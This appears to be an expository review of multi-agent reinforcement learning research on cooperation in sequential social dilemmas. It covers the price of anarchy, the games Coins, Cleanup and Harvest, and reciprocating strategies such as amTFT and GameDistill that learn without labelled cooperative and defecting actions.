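# Learning to cooperate without labelled cooperative and defecting actions

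## Social dilemmas, losses and the price of anarchy

Learning to cooperate without labelled actions is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Game theorists usually study cooperation in small games where each player has one move labelled "cooperate" and another labelled "defect". In a richer environment, such as a video game, an agent instead steps, turns, picks things up or waits, and whether it is cooperating depends on how a long series of these actions affects everyone else. A designer who wants such an agent to work with others without being exploited must either define which behaviour counts as cooperation or find a method that doesn't need a definition.

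Some researchers have agents learn a cooperative and a selfish way of playing, then use whichever matches each partner's behaviour. Others do without labels for cooperative and defecting actions and change the rewards that agents learn from, using only a measure of how well each agent is doing. A third group builds agents that take into account how their own behaviour changes what their partners learn. All of this work uses a few ideas from game theory and a few test games.

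### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
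| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Four letters stand for the payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector, and T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator. A game of this shape is a social dilemma when all of the following hold:

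- R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both. The inequality T > R goes by the name of greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. P > S goes by the name of fear, because a player facing a defector does better to defect as well.

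The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has only greed, and Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has only fear.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium, in which both players cooperate, and a bad one, in which both defect. When both cooperate, each gets 4 and would get only 3 by defecting. When both defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. Selfish players can settle in either equilibrium, so a measure of how badly selfish play can go must specify which one it uses.

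Some papers use losses instead of rewards. An agent's loss is the negative of its reward, so the agent tries to minimize it. The total loss is the sum of all agents' losses, so a low total loss means high welfare.

### From single moves to policies

Leibo and colleagues objected that the payoff table treats cooperation as a single act. Real dilemmas unfold over time, people cooperate to varying degrees, and they act on partial information while already seeing some of what others are doing. Leibo and colleagues attribute cooperativeness to policies rather than elementary actions. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, and it may be random, giving each action a probability.

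Leibo and colleagues used a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions, and a reward for each agent at each step. Agents usually see only part of the state. Each one tries to maximise its long-run reward, with later rewards counting for less. Leibo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting matters in any game where the damage from selfish play arrives late. The prisoner's dilemma is a special case with one state and two actions.

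Each agent was an independent learner that optimised its own reward and treated the other agent as part of the environment. It did not reason about what its partner was learning. When the partner changed during training, the agent detected only that the same behaviour now produced a different reward.

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, one counted as cooperation and the other as defection. To test whether a game qualifies, one takes a policy from each set and plays cooperator against cooperator, cooperator against defector, and defector against defector. The long-run payoffs give values for R, S, T and P, and the game is a sequential social dilemma if those values satisfy the inequalities above for some starting states.

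The four-cell table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with two curves, which show the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector as functions of how many agents in the group cooperate. For a game to be a social dilemma, agents must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a higher payoff than a cooperator exploited by defectors. Defectors must also do better than cooperators when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. This definition omits the condition about taking turns.

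Both versions assume that policies have already been labelled as cooperative or defecting. The states, actions and rewards of a Markov game don't identify which policies are cooperative, so whoever applies the definition has to supply the sets of cooperative and defecting policies, in practice by setting cut-offs on some measure of behaviour. The sets need not cover every policy, and one that falls between the cut-offs is neither cooperative nor defecting. Researchers still use this formulation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents with unequal payoffs, and still begins its definition with two disjoint sets of policies "said to implement cooperation and defection".

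Cooperation and social dilemmas can also be defined from the rewards, without describing behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. Applying this definition requires finding the policies that maximise the sum, and it counts them as cooperative however unevenly the players share the total. Lerer and Peysakhovich consider this natural for the symmetric games they study, but note that human preferences also take distribution into account.

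### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from three games played on a grid.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game Coins, two agents move around a five-by-five board. Each agent has its own colour, and coins of both colours appear at random. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint score if its owner takes it and subtracts 1 if the other agent does. Two equally quick agents that take every coin should end up with a joint score near zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich found roughly this when they trained each agent on its own reward. The agents picked up coins of both colours and averaged 2 points each per game. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to take only their own colour and averaged 68.

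Cleanup and Harvest are both games in which several players collect apples worth 1 each. In the five-agent version of Cleanup used by Hughes and colleagues, the apples grow in a field supplied by a body of water elsewhere on the map. Waste builds up in the water and slows apple growth in proportion, until at a high enough level no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so there are no apples until an agent cleans the water. An agent can't pick apples while it cleans, so each agent does better by staying in the field as long as others clean. If every agent stays in the field, none of them gets any apples. Economists call this a public goods dilemma.

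In Harvest, how fast an apple grows back depends on how many uncollected apples are close to it, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if its members hold back, and agents are more likely to destroy an area when more of them crowd into it. This is a commons dilemma, like that of a fishery or a shared pasture. Cooperating requires taking an action in Cleanup but holding back in Harvest, so it would be hard to write one rule for recognising cooperation in both games.

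In the original versions, agents can also fine one another with a punishment beam. Later versions differ, so results under the same name are not always comparable. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses seven agents in both games. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent loses 1 point each time it fires the cleaning beam, and an agent hit by the penalty beam loses 50, the value of fifty apples. This is much harsher than a version in which cleaning only takes time.

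The games remain in wide use. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt all three to run on graphics processors, making training at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, the earlier standard suite. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also hides some of the rules from the agents. In its version of Harvest, apples differ in colour and ripeness, and hidden rules that change between episodes determine what each kind is worth and how it grows back. Picking a ripe red apple could be harmless in one episode and ruinous in the next, so a permanent label for that action is unlikely to work.

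### The price of anarchy

If nobody says which policies are cooperative, there has to be some other way to tell whether a group is doing badly. The price of anarchy is one. It is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss that any set of policies could achieve:

price of anarchy = (total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium) / (lowest possible total loss)

The price of anarchy is at least 1. A value of 1 means that even the worst outcome selfish agents can settle into is as good as perfect coordination, while a value of 2 means they may lose twice as much as they would with perfect coordination.

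Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, illustrate it with four drivers who travel from S to E. There are two routes, one through A and one through B. Each consists of a road that slows down with traffic and a road that always takes the same time. Gemp and colleagues give a commute of 65 minutes for this network and of 80 minutes once a shortcut joins A to B. The following road times reproduce their figures:

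- S to A takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, and so does B to E.
- A to E always takes 45 minutes, and so does S to B.
- The shortcut from A to B takes no time.

Without the shortcut, two drivers take each route. Each driver spends 20 minutes on the congested road and 45 on the other, or 65 minutes in all, so the four drivers spend 260 minutes in total. A driver who switched routes would be the third on the other congested road and would need 75 minutes, so nobody switches.

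Once the shortcut opens, a driver can go from S to A to B to E, using both congested roads and neither slow one. The table shows the drivers switching to this route one at a time.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes through A only | Minutes through B only | Minutes by the shortcut | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 | – | 260 |
| 1 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 265 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 60 | 270 |
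| 3 | – | 85 | 70 | 295 |
| 4 | – | – | 80 | 320 |

The first driver to switch cuts their journey from 65 minutes to 50 but adds a total of 20 minutes to the others' journeys. The next three cut theirs from 75 to 60, 75 to 70 and 85 to 80. Each driver gains by switching, but once all four have switched, each journey takes 15 minutes longer than before the road opened. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes instead of 80. The shortcut is faster whatever the others do, because a congested road never takes more than 40 minutes and the road it replaces always takes 45, so the only equilibrium is for all four drivers to take the shortcut.

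The lowest possible total is still 260, which the drivers could reach by all ignoring the new road. The price of anarchy is therefore 320/260, or about 1.23. An extra road can lengthen everyone's journey, an effect known as Braess's paradox. As an example of the reverse, Gemp and colleagues mention that New York closed part of Broadway in 2009 to relieve congestion.

The ratio has weaknesses as a measure. It requires positive losses, and adding the same constant to every loss changes it without changing the equilibria or the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, subtracting each payoff in the table from 5 gives positive losses that total 8 for mutual defection and 4 for mutual cooperation, so the price of anarchy is 2. Subtracting from 10 instead gives totals of 18 and 14, a ratio of about 1.29, although the game is strategically the same. Gemp and colleagues point out that a suitable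 constant can make the ratio arbitrarily high or arbitrarily close to 1. A value of 1.23 is therefore more meaningful for commuting times, which have a natural zero, than for points in a video game.

The price of anarchy is also infeasible to compute in most games, because it requires finding both the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. For Coins and Cleanup, Gemp and colleagues instead compare agents' results with those of agents trained on the group's total. This is a sensible substitute, but its accuracy depends on how close that training comes to the best possible outcome.

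### What "agnostic" means

The four drivers' travel times alone were enough to show that the group was losing an hour between them. Taking the shortcut could be called defection, but the calculation didn't need that label, and it would be the same if A and B were computer servers. D3C, the method Gemp and colleagues propose for changing agents' incentives, relies on this. They describe it as "agnostic to any action or strategy semantics", where semantics means what an action stands for. The mechanism takes in the agents' losses and needs no information about whether a move cleans a river or steals a coin. It should therefore also apply where no high-level action can be called cooperation or defection.

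Gemp and colleagues also claim that the mechanism can be attached to any group of learning algorithms, because it changes the reward each agent learns from but not how the agent learns from it. Their experiments cover only a few algorithms, so the claim rests more on the mechanism's design than on broad testing.

A method that doesn't need actions labelled as cooperative or defecting still depends on the designer's judgement. In Coins, a designer decided that a player should lose 2 points, rather than half a point, when the other player takes one of their coins. With a half-point penalty, grabbing every coin would raise the joint score, and there would be no dilemma to find in the losses.

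## Why cooperative and defecting actions are hard to identify

Actions in the game Coins are easy to label. An agent cooperates if it takes only coins of its own colour and defects if it takes the other agent's coins. Few games have a rule this simple. Gemp and colleagues note that in rich environments, cooperative and defecting actions may be hard to extract or may not exist. Both problems occur in the standard test games.

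### Cooperation takes many steps and comes in degrees

Leibo and colleagues built a two-player game called Gathering, in which each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. An agent has eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing a beam and standing still. Two hits from the beam remove an agent from the game for a set time. A hit earns no direct reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

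An agent can take 8^1000 different sequences of actions in a 1,000-step episode. None of the eight actions is defection by itself. A left turn may start an attack or lead to the next apple, and a single shot may miss. Leibo and colleagues treat frequent firing as defection, which can only be observed over many steps. It is also a matter of degree. A policy that fires on 1% of steps is more aggressive than one that never fires and less aggressive than one that fires on 20%, and the rules don't specify how much firing counts as defection.

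How much an agent fires also depends on its skill. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering. Their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent that rarely fires may therefore be peaceful, or it may not have learned to aim.

In Wolfpack, the other game, two wolves chase a prey, and the reward for a capture is larger if both are nearby. Larger networks led to more cooperation in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways: meeting first and then hunting together, or having one wolf find the prey and wait for its partner before catching it. A rule that classified wolves as cooperating only when they moved side by side would miss the second way.

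### The same action can protect or exploit

In the version of Harvest used by Hughes and colleagues, a hit from the punishment beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. An agent could fire to drive a rival away from a patch of apples, or to punish a rival for stripping the patch bare. Hughes and colleagues trained some agents with an added penalty for earning less than others, and one such agent in a group of five could keep the apples growing by fining those that overharvested. An observer who only counted shots might have called it the most aggressive member of the group. The group also lost a large part of its reward to the fines.

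In one experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), only one of twelve agents could fire a beam, which temporarily removed the agents it hit from the game. That agent learned to keep the others out of a territory. It earned more than they did and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the others mostly failed to harvest sustainably. Because the same shots excluded rivals and preserved the resource, an observer could justify labelling them either cooperative or defecting.

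Demir and colleagues use a more careful rule for Harvest, under which hitting an agent that isn't defecting counts as defection. This is sensible, but labelling a shot then requires labelling its target. One of their experiments also shows that counting shots reveals little about how agents are behaving. Five agents received a reward of 1.5 per apple and five received 0.5, and all had an extra incentive to keep rewards equal. Both groups fired equally often, but the higher-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the lower-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap.

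### Some groups need agents to behave differently

When Gemp and colleagues trained five agents on the group's total reward in Cleanup, three always ended up eating apples while two cleaned the river. A rule that counted cleaning as cooperation and eating as defection would label the three eaters defectors, although they too were trained to maximise the total. If the two cleaners stopped, the same eating would contribute to a collapse. Whether an eater is cooperating therefore depends on what the other four agents are doing, not only on its own policy.

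Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this difficulty in their two-player games by assuming that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that the players still cooperate if each follows its part of a different cooperative plan. This assumption is reasonable in Coins, where each player only has to leave the other's coins alone.

The same assumption would fail in Cleanup. Suppose five agents have two cooperative plans. In plan X, agents 1 and 2 clean while the rest eat. In plan Y, agents 3 and 4 clean while the rest eat. If agents 1 and 2 follow plan Y and the other three follow plan X, nobody cleans and no apples grow, even though every agent is following a cooperative plan. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that without exchangeability the players must also solve a coordination problem, which they leave to others.

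### The number of actions grows quickly

Even a game with explicit moves called "cooperate" and "defect" becomes hard to describe as the number of players grows. Gemp and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. With n players, each makes n − 1 binary choices, so each has 2^(n−1) possible actions. A payoff table needs an entry for every combination of the players' actions, for a total of (2^(n−1))^n = 2^(n(n−1)) entries.

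| Players | Actions per player | Entries in the payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 512 | 2^90, or about 1.2 × 10^27 |

With ten players, each player has 512 actions, of which one cooperates with everybody and one defects against everybody. The other 510 cooperate with some players and defect against others, so they can't be labelled simply as cooperative or defecting. In this game, each player also wants the others to defect against one another, so player 3 benefits when player 1 defects against player 2. Gemp and colleagues give each player a loss that varies smoothly with everyone's choices and can be calculated without a table of every outcome.

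### How researchers label policies in practice

Leibo and colleagues measure aggression in Gathering by the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fires its beam divided by the time both agents are in play. A policy counts as cooperative if its rate is below a threshold α_c and as defecting if it is above a threshold α_d.

Leibo and colleagues give no numbers for these thresholds and instead sorted policies by the conditions in which the agents had trained. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce and a tagged agent stayed out of the game for a long time, so policies from those settings served as defectors, and policies from settings with plentiful apples and short absences served as cooperators. In Wolfpack, the cooperators came from settings with a large bonus for joint captures and a wide radius within which a wolf counted as present, and the defectors came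 from settings where both were small.

Leibo and colleagues then played policies from the two sets against each other to test each setting. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, while Wolfpack also produced versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. Some settings failed the inequalities and were not social dilemmas, so the procedure tests whether the labels fit. But someone must still decide beforehand that aggression, or hunting alone, is the behaviour that matters.

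Hughes and colleagues produced their labelled policies by altering the games with rules specific to each one. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation.

Guo and colleagues used the same procedure in all nine SocialJax environments. They trained agents on a common reward, typically the group's total, to get cooperative policies, and on their own rewards to get defecting ones. They then ran mixed groups for 30 episodes and plotted the results as a Schelling diagram, the pair of payoff curves that Hughes and colleagues use.

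For ten agents, the diagram needs only 20 numbers, ten on each curve, because it gives each agent a single label and does not record which agents cooperate.

The diagrams show differences between the games that a single score would not. In Clean Up, SocialJax's version of Cleanup, apples don't grow until at least three cooperators clean the river. Once enough agents are cleaning, another agent gains by defecting. In the open version of Harvest, one defector is enough to do severe damage, because it takes the last apple in a patch. When the apples are split between two rooms, severe damage takes more than one defector, because a lone defector that has emptied one room must then find its way into the other.

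These labels record which reward each agent trained on, so applying them doesn't require inspecting the agents' behaviour or judging what each action means. Lerer and Peysakhovich obtain the two strategies for their reciprocating agent in much the same way. This makes methods that use labels less different from methods like D3C that don't, because both can start from the same rewards.

Faults in the training also affect labels obtained this way. Under a common reward, an idle agent receives as much as a hard-working one, so an agent can learn to let others do the work and still be labelled a cooperator. Guo and colleagues got better results in Clean Up when agents shared only part of their rewards, which suggests that better cooperators were available than the agents they labelled as cooperators.

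The choice of policies can even affect which dilemma a game appears to be. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments with Coins, a defector paired with a cooperator earned 109, more than either of two cooperators, and left its partner with −56, less than either of two defectors. These payoffs show both greed and fear, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Guo and colleagues' diagram for Coins, an agent does better to cooperate when its partner cooperates, so there is fear but no greed. Differences between the two versions of the game may explain part of this, but the trained policies also differ, and the payoffs depend on both the policies and the rules.

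Guo and colleagues also measure behaviour directly, with a separate measure for each game. In Coins, they count how many coins of its own colour an agent collects. An agent that collects coins of every colour also collects its own, so agents trained on their own rewards still scored about 101, compared with 164 for agents trained on the common reward. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the proportion of collected coins that are the agent's own colour.

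Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by counting the apples left on the map. In the open version, agents trained to be altruistic left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for agents trained on the common reward. But the altruistic agents' return was about 255, compared with 420 for the others, because they held back from apples they could have picked safely. A group that never picked an apple would score high on this measure and get no reward.

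### What a wrong label does to a reciprocating agent

A reciprocating agent acts on its labels during play, so mislabelling a move changes how it treats its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strict agent of this kind called Grim. At each step, Grim compares its partner's move with the move its own cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. After the first mismatch, it defects for the rest of the game.

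Suppose agents A and B both use Grim in Coins, and a coin of B's colour lies one square up and one square to the right of B. B can reach it in two steps by going up first or right first. A's cooperative policy would go up in B's position, but B goes right. A classifies this as defection and starts taking coins of both colours. B sees A taking its coins and does the same. Both now defect, although neither set out to gain at the other's expense.

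In the experiments, two Grim agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two agents that always defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent averaged 63 when paired with a copy of itself. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy and tolerates small gains, so it doesn't retaliate when its partner takes a different but equally good route to a coin.

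Grim treated unconditional cooperators no better. A cooperator averaged −56 against Grim, the same as against a defector, while Grim scored 109. Their joint score was 53, compared with 136 for two cooperators. Grim's mistake greatly reduced its partner's score but raised its own, so an agent that judged its labels by its own reward would have no reason to correct them.

Judging partners by how much they earn can produce wrong labels too. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one with an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the prisoner without a record cooperates and the one with a record defects, the cooperator serves three years and the defector five. Anyone who assumed that the prisoner with the shorter sentence defected would blame the wrong one. Demir and colleagues correct for this by scoring each agent's result within its own range of possible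 outcomes, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1.

### Labels can still help the analyst

Labels can help researchers even when the agents don't need them. The total loss shows that a group is doing badly but not why. In Clean Up, agents trained on their own rewards earned nothing, and the Schelling diagram helps explain why they continued to earn nothing. An agent that cleaned alone would get no apples until others joined in. Leibo and colleagues also had to measure cooperation to discover that larger networks affected it in opposite ways in Gathering and Wolfpack, even though both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

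Gemp and colleagues use labels this way themselves. To show what their agents learned in Coins, they plot the percentage of collected coins that match the agent's colour, and they describe the agents as cooperating, defecting for a while and then cooperating again. D3C doesn't use that percentage in training, so if it were a poor measure of cooperation, the graph would be misleading but the agents would behave the same. A reciprocating agent that relied on a poor measure, however, could punish a partner that had done nothing wrong.

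## Learning cooperative and defecting strategies, then reciprocating

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. A reciprocating agent cooperates with partners that cooperate and stops cooperating with those that don't, so a selfish partner can earn more by cooperating than by exploiting it. The reciprocating agent's designer doesn't need to control the partner's rewards or training, which makes reciprocity attractive for interacting with unfamiliar agents, such as those from another company, whose owners may refuse to change their incentives.

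The best-known reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts a repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists four features that Axelrod thought explained its success: tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, is easy for a partner to understand, retaliates, and forgives. If one player commits to tit-for-tat, the other does best by cooperating.

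Reciprocating by copying another player's move requires moves that are labelled as cooperation or defection. For games without these labels, researchers have replaced the two moves with two learned policies, one cooperative and one defecting, or with a scale that runs from cooperation to defection.

### Training two policies and punishing defection

Lerer and Peysakhovich call their version approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The agent can practise a game in advance but plays an unknown partner only once, so it has to detect and respond to defection within that game.

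Selfish agents that remember past rounds may still not learn tit-for-tat, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that learners can be drawn to it more strongly than to cooperation, even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. They therefore train the cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and the defecting policy on each agent's own reward.

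During play, the agent does the following:

1. It follows the cooperative policy and watches what its partner does.
2. If the partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the recommended one. Both simulated players cooperate from then on.
3. It compares the partner's average reward in the two halves. The difference, called the debit, estimates how much the partner gained by deviating. The agent adds it to a running total.
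4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent calculates how many steps of defection would cost the partner more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1.
5. It defects for that many steps, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

Suppose the partner has gained 1 point by taking a coin, α is 2, and mutual defection earns the partner 0.1 points less per step than cooperation. The agent must then defect for more than 20 steps. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but let the partner take more before the agent reacted. A higher α would deter defection more strongly but make each false alarm more harmful.

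Under ordinary tit-for-tat, a player that has defected must cooperate before the other player will cooperate again. An amTFT agent returns to cooperation when the punishment ends, whatever its partner did during it. This stops two agents from retaliating forever, but it also gives a constant defector a new chance to exploit the agent after every punishment. To counter this, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α with each punishment.

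They also prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The proof requires that the partner would lose more from permanent mutual defection than the most it could gain from one deviation, adjusted for the punishment starting a step later. It also assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable and always split the total the same way, and that the partner can't improve on the defecting policy while being punished.

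In the Coins tournament, amTFT averaged −14 points against a defector, compared with −56 for an unconditional cooperator. Its partners earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator's partners earned 41 points less. The opponents were all trained with the same procedures as the agent, so this was a weak test of cooperation with unfamiliar agents.

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a harder test by pairing a fixed amTFT agent with a selfish agent that learned Coins from scratch and could therefore look for any way to cheat. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, and both agents ended up with more than two selfish agents would have. When the learner was paired with an agent that always cooperated, it learned to exploit that agent. They also tried the test in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns 1 point and makes the other player lose 2, but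 the learning algorithm was unstable in the settings the test required.

To be this precise, the agent has to see its partner's actions, know how they affect the partner's rewards, and simulate the game repeatedly while playing it, which takes a lot of computation. A learned estimate of those rewards could replace the simulations, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found this difficult because errors build up from step to step.

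### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

An agent that can't see what its partner is doing can still see how well it is doing itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, base a simpler strategy on this. The agent trains the same two policies as amTFT, cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold, and defects while it is below. The threshold is

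T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

where ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its leniency. If the two averages are 1 and 0.2 and α is 0.25, the agent defects whenever its average falls below 0.8. In a short game luck matters more, so the agent simulates many games in advance and calculates a separate threshold for each step.

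Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a game called Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but if they survive the swim to the other side, they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating therefore means leaving the young fish for the partner. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. A partner that has defected can win back cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

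They prove that, in the long run, a cooperating partner receives the full rewards of cooperation, and a partner that holds the agent below its threshold gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that each pair of policies always leads to the same long-run average reward, whatever state the game starts in. Harvest breaks this assumption within an episode, because stripped patches stay bare. One early mistake there could keep an agent's average permanently below the threshold.

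Waiting for results also takes time. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a risky version of their Pong game, in which each point scored has a one-in-ten chance of taking 20 points from the other player, instead of always taking 2. The expected loss is the same, but a defector can score six times and still have a better-than-even chance of having done no damage. The table compares the strategies over fixed-length games, which lasted 1,000 steps in the risky version.

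| Game | Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to a defector's own | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Consequentialist | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Consequentialist | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the strategy that needs less computation did slightly better than amTFT. In the risky version, it lost much more to defectors than amTFT did, and its partners did better by defecting. amTFT estimates the expected harm when the partner acts, so bad luck doesn't affect its estimate in the same way.

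The consequentialist agent can also mistake a partner's bad luck for defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which a person divides money by choosing between two dice, one likely to give an even split and one unlikely to. If someone chose the first die and still got an uneven split, a consequentialist would treat them as a defector. People in the experiment also relied heavily on the outcome, so the strategy may resemble human judgement even where it is unfair.

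### Finding the strategies in recorded play

*Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) presents GameDistill, a method intended to find cooperation and defection in recordings of play, without training agents on summed rewards. Two untrained agents first move more or less at random in a small version of Coins, with a three-by-three board and one coin at a time. Whenever an agent receives a reward, GameDistill saves the last three states of the game. A neural network then learns to predict both agents' rewards and the colour of the coin from each saved sequence. The network represents each sequence as a list of 100 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts these lists into two groups. For each group, another network learns to predict the next action from the current state, and this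 network serves as the group's policy.

To check the results, Badjatiya and colleagues ran each policy with the red agent alone on the board. The agent took 8.4% of the blue coins under one policy and 99.4% under the other. The clustering had therefore produced two clearly different behaviours, but the researchers supplied the names after seeing what each policy did, calling the first cooperative and the second defecting.

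The algorithm always returns two groups, because Badjatiya and colleagues fixed the number in advance. This works in Coins, where an agent either takes its partner's coins or leaves them. In a game with several ways to cooperate, or with degrees of cooperation, the algorithm would still return two groups, and they might differ in something irrelevant, such as which side of the board the agent was on.

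Predicting the colour of the coin is also a hint from the designer, because colour and the identity of the collector together determine whether a pickup in Coins harms anyone. Badjatiya and colleagues say the extra quantities to predict depend on the game, so someone has to choose them for each new one. The rewards alone might have been enough in Coins, because the partner loses 2 points as soon as a harmful pickup happens. But in Harvest, taking the last apple in a patch earns the same immediate reward as taking a safe one, and the harm comes long after the three saved states. In Cleanup, cleaning earns nothing, and an agent can't get from the river to an apple in three states, so the saved sequences would hardly ever show cleaning.

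Once an agent has the two policies, it chooses between them at each step, as though playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Badjatiya and colleagues train this choice with a status-quo loss, which makes the agent consider what would happen if both players repeated their last actions for κ more steps. The imagined return from time t is

R̂_t = ((1 − γ^κ) / (1 − γ)) r_(t−1) + γ^κ R_t

where r_(t−1) is the last reward, R_t is the discounted return the agent went on to receive, and γ is the discount. At each step the agent draws κ at random from 1 to 10. With γ at 0.96 and κ at 10, the repeated rounds count for about 8.4 times the last reward.

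In this prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Over ten imagined rounds, a player therefore loses about 25 if exploited, 17 under mutual defection and 8 under mutual cooperation. The exploited player soon switches to defection, which leaves both players comparing mutual defection with mutual cooperation.

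Pairs of agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. But Badjatiya and colleagues also trained an agent in Coins against a partner that always cooperated, and the agent learned to defect every time. They present this as a strength, because the agent can adapt to exploit others. It also means that the agent cooperates with partners that will stop cooperating if it doesn't, rather than reciprocating.

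### Cooperating by degrees

A partner that fires its beam occasionally deserves a different response from one that fires constantly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, gave agents a continuous scale of responses. They trained a cooperative and a defecting policy by changing how much weight an agent's training gave to the other player's reward, then blended the two:

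π_w = wπ_C + (1 − w)π_D

The cooperation degree w ranges from 0 to 1, and the blend averages the two policies' probabilities for each action. The scale only ranks policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

The agent uses a neural network to estimate its partner's degree of cooperation from recent play. Wang and colleagues trained the network on recordings of the two original policies, labelled 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. When they tested it on blends of the two policies that were not in the training data, its estimates rose almost linearly with the true degree.

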